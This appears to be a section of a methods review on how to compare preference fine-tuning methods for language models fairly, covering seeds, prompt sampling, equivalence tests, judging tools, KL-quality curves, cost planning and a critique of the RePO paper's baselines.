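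Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) say in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that they averaged their main results over three seeds and used paired t-tests with a Bonferroni correction, but their main tables list only the means. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method, CU-DPO, led Step-DPO by 3.0, 4.4 and 4.1 points on three sets of maths problems. Step-DPO is a DPO variant that learns from single steps of a solution.

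Each set has 150 test problems, and the runs from all three seeds are tested on the same ones. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from training, but it doesn't make the problems more representative. CU-DPO's average lead over all 450 problems is 3.8 points. If the two methods' results correlate at 0.5 across problems, the choice of problems alone gives that lead a standard error of up to 2.3 points. The direction of the lead is consistent, but a new set of problems could plausibly give a lead near zero.

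### Showing that two methods are equal

Researchers often want to report that a simpler or cheaper method is as good as a complicated one. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't establish this, because a small or noisy experiment will nearly always produce one. In Li's test, the hinge loss scored within 0.1 points of DPO, but the interval for the gap ran from −3.3 to 3.5.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two methods differ by a meaningful amount, and the data must show otherwise. Before seeing the results, researchers state the smallest difference that would matter in practice, as Afrin and Shihab recommend. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin on either side of zero. The usual version combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking a 90% interval.

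Suppose a difference of 2 points would matter for the two methods that win 28% of prompts. If seed noise is 1 point and each method is run once, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points and the 90% interval is the measured gap ± 3.5. This interval is too wide to fit between −2 and 2, so the experiment could not show equivalence even if the two scores were identical.

To have an 80% chance of showing that two methods are equivalent when they truly are equal, researchers would need to reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points. Ten seeds per method and about 7,500 prompts would be enough. Increasing only the seeds or only the prompts would not, because the choice of prompts could still contribute up to 1.6 points to the standard error with 805 prompts, and training noise would still contribute 1.4 points with one seed per method.

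Researchers may only need to show that a cheaper method is not much worse than its rival. They then check whether the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference stays above the largest loss they would accept. If that limit is 2 points and the standard error is 2.1 points, a method that scored 1.5 points higher than its rival would just meet it, but the same result would be far too weak to show that the method was better.

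## Planning and reporting a complete comparison

Published rankings often conflict because research groups use different training software, judges and search budgets. Several recent papers offer tools or rules that remove some of these differences. None is enough alone, so a good plan combines them and fills the remaining gaps.

### Shared training code

When the code for each method comes from a different source, a comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of its implementation. Kim and colleagues adapted DPO, IPO and KTO from one library, but adapted two other DPO variants, RPO and TDPO, from separate public repositories. RPO and TDPO scored lowest of the preference methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard at both model sizes. Their losses may be worse, or some detail of the code may have lowered their scores.

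Li's OXRL runs 51 training algorithms with the same model loading, data handling and optimiser. A researcher can add a method by writing only its loss function. Li also released the configuration files and raw test outputs, so other researchers can compare a new loss with existing results.

The drawback of shared code is that one mistake can affect every method. The fault that stopped OXRL's seeds from working affected both SFT and the preference methods. Shared code also does not determine which settings each method should use. Li writes that the 20 preference losses ran with their published defaults, but SimPO's β was far below the range its developers recommend.

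Shared code also needs someone who knows each method well. Li describes Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45, when DPO's starts at 0.69. But Cal-DPO adds two squared errors to the usual term, each measured from a target of 1/(2β). If β was 0.1, as it was for DPO, the loss starts at

$$0.69 + 5^2 + 5^2 = 50.7$$

so a final value of 10 to 45 would be an improvement. Before relying on shared code, researchers should check that it reproduces a published result for each method they plan to compare.

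### One tool for judging

JudgeArena, from Lushtaku and colleagues, does the same job for evaluation. The user picks the benchmark, the two models and the judge as separate options, and so can change the judge without changing anything else. The program saves the verdict on every prompt, along with the command, the judge's instructions, the length limits and the software versions. Other researchers can use the saved verdicts to run a paired test or look for the prompts that decided the result.

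Scores from JudgeArena don't belong in the same table as published ones. By default, the judge gives each answer a mark from 0 to 10, and the program converts the two marks into a win probability:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

If A is marked 8 and its opponent 7, A scores 57%, and marks of 10 and 0 give A only 95%. A model that was one mark better on every prompt would therefore score 57%, but it would score 100% on a benchmark that counts wins.

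The conversion can also change which model comes first. Suppose A is one mark better on 70% of prompts and three marks worse on the rest. A wins most of the prompts, but its score is

$$0.7 \times 0.574 + 0.3 \times 0.289 = 0.489$$

and B comes out slightly ahead. Giving more weight to large differences is reasonable, but researchers should choose this rule before they see the results. They also need to score every baseline again with the same tool.

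### Released training runs

Mahadik and colleagues released the benchmark scores and training time of every checkpoint they evaluated. Anyone can use these records to test a rule for choosing DPO settings, such as dropping the worst half after 20% of training, without training a model. Producing the records took 11,849 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

The records are less useful for comparing methods. They cover only DPO, with one seed per setting, and the release omits the model checkpoints because of their size. Other researchers therefore can't run those models on new prompts, and they would have to repeat the SFT to start another method from the same checkpoint. Releasing the SFT checkpoint and the final models' answers would solve much of this. Answers to a few thousand prompts take up little space, and other researchers could have a new judge evaluate them.

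### Quality against distance from the starting model

A single best score hides how far a method had to move the model to reach it. Some researchers therefore plot quality against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's answers differ from what the reference model would write. In the notation used earlier for DPO, it is the average log-ratio over answers that the trained model itself writes:

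$$D = \text{average over } x \text{ and } y \sim \pi_\theta \text{ of } \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the trained model gives one of its answers a log-probability of −40 and the reference model gives the same answer −52, that answer contributes 12 to the average.

To draw the curve, researchers:

1. Train each method several times, varying β and the learning rate so that some runs change the model a little and others a lot.
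2. Have every trained model answer the same prompts, then calculate its distance and its score.
3. Plot each run as a point, with distance along the bottom and score up the side.
4. For each method, connect the runs that no other run beats on score at the same or a smaller distance. This line is called the Pareto front.

Suppose two methods have these fronts (the numbers are invented):

| Distance from the reference | Method A's score | Method B's score |
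|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 19 |
| 15 | 22 | 25 |
| 40 | 28 | 26 |

A table of best scores would put A ahead, 28 to 26. But the curves show B scoring 3 points higher than A at distances of 5 and 15. B also reaches a score of 25 at a distance of 15, while A reaches that score only at about 27. B is the better choice for a developer who wants to keep most of the starting model's behaviour, and A is better for one who cares only about the top score.

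Gorbatovski and colleagues drew such curves for eight methods, using at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored higher than the pointwise ones, though the error margins overlapped. A large β keeps a DPO model near its reference, but ORPO and ASFT have no reference model in their losses, so their curves don't begin near zero distance even when β is large. Researchers may therefore need to add runs with lower learning rates to compare these two methods with DPO at small distances.

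The distance on these curves adds up over tokens, so a model that writes answers twice as long can double its distance with the same change per token. The front keeps only the best runs, which favours a method with more runs. It also hides any drop in quality when training goes too far, but plotting every run would show that drop. A judge's bias towards long answers affects the curve as much as it affects a table. I would not replace the main score with a curve, but a careful search already produces most of the runs needed to plot one.

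### Reporting requirements

Afrin and Shihab list the minimum information needed to repeat one of their experiments. Their study is about how to select DPO training data, but nearly all of the list also applies to comparisons between fine-tuning methods.

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Starting model | exact checkpoint, tokenizer and chat template |
| Writing the answers | temperature, other sampling settings, length limit, stop strings |
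| Judges | exact checkpoints and any conversion of their scores |
| Training | reference model, β, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, passes through the data |
| Choice of pairs | selection rule and treatment of near-ties |
| Evaluation | prompt split, independent checks, tests with verifiable answers |
| Statistics | test across seeds, interval, equivalence margin, correction for multiple tests |

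They also require both sides to use the same number of preference pairs, training steps, generated tokens and judge calls, unless a paper separately reports a comparison at equal cost. Matching all four quantities suits a comparison between two versions of DPO. It can't work for comparing offline DPO with an online method such as PPO, so the equal-cost comparison is the useful one in that case.

They also propose controlling for the size of the update. One method may outperform another only because its data or loss changes the model's weights more. Researchers can test this by training with the other method until the weights have moved equally far. If the lead disappears, a higher learning rate might have produced the same gain.

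The study itself shows how hard such rules are to follow. Afrin and Shihab ran one of their five planned comparisons. They also didn't record the exact revisions of the models they downloaded, and acknowledge that they can't reconstruct them. Software that writes the record during the run, as JudgeArena does, is more dependable than a checklist filled in at the end.

### Preregistration and shared leaderboards

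Besides setting the smallest difference that would matter, researchers can preregister the comparison by publishing a dated plan that names the claim, the base models, the settings to search, the main score and the rule for handling failed runs. They can still change the plan, but readers will see what changed. This makes it harder to pick the most favourable of ten benchmarks after seeing the results. Preregistration doesn't correct a search range that favours one method, and it can't reveal trials that someone ran before writing the plan. It still seems worth doing, since the plan takes about a page.

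A shared leaderboard of methods would go further. Most leaderboards rank finished models, which differ in size and data as well as in training method. Li presents OXRL as a "living community benchmark" to which others can add methods under fixed conditions. Such a leaderboard would also need a fixed search budget, or entrants who tried more settings would have an advantage. Luck would still inflate the top score. If 50 equally good methods enter and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. To check for this, the organisers could retrain the leading few methods with new seeds and test them on prompts that no entrant has seen.

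### A plan for two methods and three base models

Suppose a team wants to know whether SimPO beats DPO on models of about 8 billion parameters that have had SFT. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Publish the plan, including the smallest lead that would matter, say 2 points. Choose three pretrained models from different families and give each the same SFT.
2. For each method on each base model, try nine settings: three learning rates combined with three values of β from that method's own range. Plan every run at full length but stop it at 30%.
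3. Choose the best setting on prompts reserved for tuning. If it lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid, and allow the other method the same number of extra runs.
4. Train the chosen setting to the end with three new seeds.
5. Compare the two methods' answers directly on fresh prompts, with judges from two companies and a sample of human votes. Add tests with fixed answers to catch any damage to other skills.
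6. Publish every score, including those from the search, and the final models' answers.

For one method on one base model, the search takes as much compute as 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 full runs, and the final training takes 3 more. Two methods on three base models give six such cases, so the total is 6 × 5.7, or about 34 full runs. Training all nine settings to the end and adding two seeds for the winner would take 6 × 11 = 66. That total counts the winning search run as one of the three seeds, although that run probably won partly by luck. Using three new seeds instead would raise the total to 72.

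The shorter search can pick the wrong setting because rankings at 30% of training only roughly predict the final ones, and the evidence that they do comes from DPO. If SimPO's rankings take longer to settle, the plan would put SimPO at a disadvantage. The team could check this by finishing all nine SimPO runs on one base model, which would take the compute of 6.3 more full runs.

What a full run costs depends mostly on the model and the data. Dividing the training hours that Mahadik and colleagues report by the number of settings they tried gives these estimates, in H100 GPU-hours:

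| Model and preference data | One full DPO run | Plan with short search | Plan with full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, UltraFeedback | 5 | 190 | 360 |
| Qwen3 8B, UltraFeedback | 19 | 640 | 1,240 |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolci | 105 | 3,600 | 6,900 |
| Qwen3 14B, Dolci | 165 | 5,700 | 10,900 |

At Li's assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the short plan for an 8B model would cost about $1,900 on UltraFeedback and $10,800 on Dolci, which has over four times as many pairs.

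Li's study of around 240 runs took 235 GPU-hours, or about $705 at $3 per GPU-hour. The runs averaged about 1 GPU-hour each because most trained small models on short maths answers. The runs by Mahadik and colleagues averaged about 60 GPU-hours, and their whole project would cost about $35,500 at the same rate. Careful work on small models is therefore affordable, but Li's total is a poor guide to the cost of comparing chat models.

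The estimates in the table leave out SFT and evaluation. For Mahadik and colleagues, evaluation added 40% to the training cost overall and 90% in the UltraFeedback experiments, where the training runs were short but the benchmarks took just as long. An online method would also take more GPU time. In Li's 1.5B experiments, a version of GRPO took about six times as long as SFT and needed two GPUs instead of one.

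### Where extra money buys certainty

A team with money left over can add seeds or base models. Suppose the true gap between the methods has a standard deviation of 3 points across base models, and each run varies by 1 point between seeds. With $n$ base models and $k$ seeds per method, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 2 \times 1^2/k}{n}}$$

The table also shows the training required if the nine-setting search is repeated for every base model. The last column uses the larger multipliers needed when there are few base models.

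| Base models | Seeds | Full-run equivalents | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 22 | 1.9 | ±8.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 34 | 1.8 | ±7.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 1.7 | ±5.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 44 | 1.35 | ±3.5 |

Going from one seed to three on the same three base models takes 12 more full runs and barely narrows the interval. Adding a fourth base model takes less compute and narrows the interval by about a third.

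I would therefore change the plan if the claim is about base models in general. With one seed on each of four base models, the budget still covers two extra seeds of each method on one of them, for about 34 full runs in total. The extra seeds give a rough measure of training noise and some chance of catching a method that occasionally collapses.

Adding seeds is better than adding base models if the gap hardly differs between base models. If its standard deviation across models is 0.5 points instead of 3, three models with three seeds give a standard error of 0.55, while six models with one seed give 0.61 and use more compute. More seeds are also better for a developer who cares about one particular model. For that model, one seed per method gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and ten give 0.45. Including the search, ten seeds use as much compute as about 25 full runs, which is less than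 the original plan.

None of these figures includes the noise from the choice of prompts. The team should add prompts first, because that usually takes far fewer resources than training more models.

### Questions to ask about a published claim

A reader can't rerun most comparisons, but the answers to a few questions are often in the appendix:

1. Which methods does the new one beat, and on which base models and tests?
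2. Did every method get the same search, and was the best value at the edge of it?
3. Did the methods start from the same model, with the training stages each one needs?
4. Would the lead survive new training seeds and new prompts?
5. Does it hold with another judge and after correction for length?
6. Does the same baseline get the same score everywhere in the paper?

Kim and colleagues introduced RePO in a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract, they report "consistent performance gains" on maths and human preference data. RePO beat DPO on every chat benchmark, but the older KTO beat RePO on Arena-Hard and on all five maths tests with the 4-billion-parameter model.

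Kim and colleagues tuned the methods unevenly. For chat, they tuned mainly on the 1.7B model and reused the settings at 4B. Every method ended up with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the highest value they tried, so some might have done better with a higher one. For maths, they searched settings only for RePO and its simplified version, which they trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all the other methods. They say they kept the baselines' settings uniform to isolate the effect of the objective, but the tenfold difference in learning rate confounds that effect. RePO's 3-point lead over DPO on GSM8K at 1.7B could come from the learning rate alone.

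The main runs also started from pretrained models, apparently without an SFT stage, so RePO's large leads over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 may shrink when both methods start from SFT models.

RePO's lead over KTO is much less secure. In raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, it was 4.7 points at 1.7B and 4.3 at 4B, but it shrank after length control, which suggests that longer answers account for part of it. On MT-Bench at 1.7B, KTO scored higher with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while RePO scored higher with GPT-5.1. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues score all the methods on maths with five seeds, but these seeds change only the answers that a trained model writes, so they don't show how the scores would change if the model were trained again.

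The most surprising problem is that the DPO baseline has different scores in the main maths results and in a later experiment on the same models and tests, while RePO's scores are identical in both.

| Model and test | DPO, main results | DPO, later experiment | RePO, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GSM8K | 77.3 | 72.6 | 80.5 |
| 1.7B, MATH | 53.4 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| 4B, GSM8K | 87.9 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
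| 4B, MATH | 56.7 | 63.7 | 65.5 |

RePO's lead on MATH at 4B is 8.9 points against one DPO result and 1.8 against the other.

The difference also weakens the paper's explanation of why RePO works. In the later experiment, Kim and colleagues added about 30,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was a complete, correct solution and the rejected answer was the same solution with its end cut off. On GSM8K at 1.7B, this raised DPO's score from 72.6 to 77.7 and left RePO's almost unchanged. They conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for complete solutions, which DPO has to learn from extra data. But in the main results, DPO scored 77.3 without the extra pairs. Measured from that score, the gain is 0.4 points rather than about 5, which is small enough to be chance.

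RePO probably beats DPO at chat on these two Qwen3 models with this training recipe. It is still unclear whether anyone should choose RePO over KTO. Tuning the learning rate for both methods on the 4B model, then training each with several new seeds, would test this with little compute.
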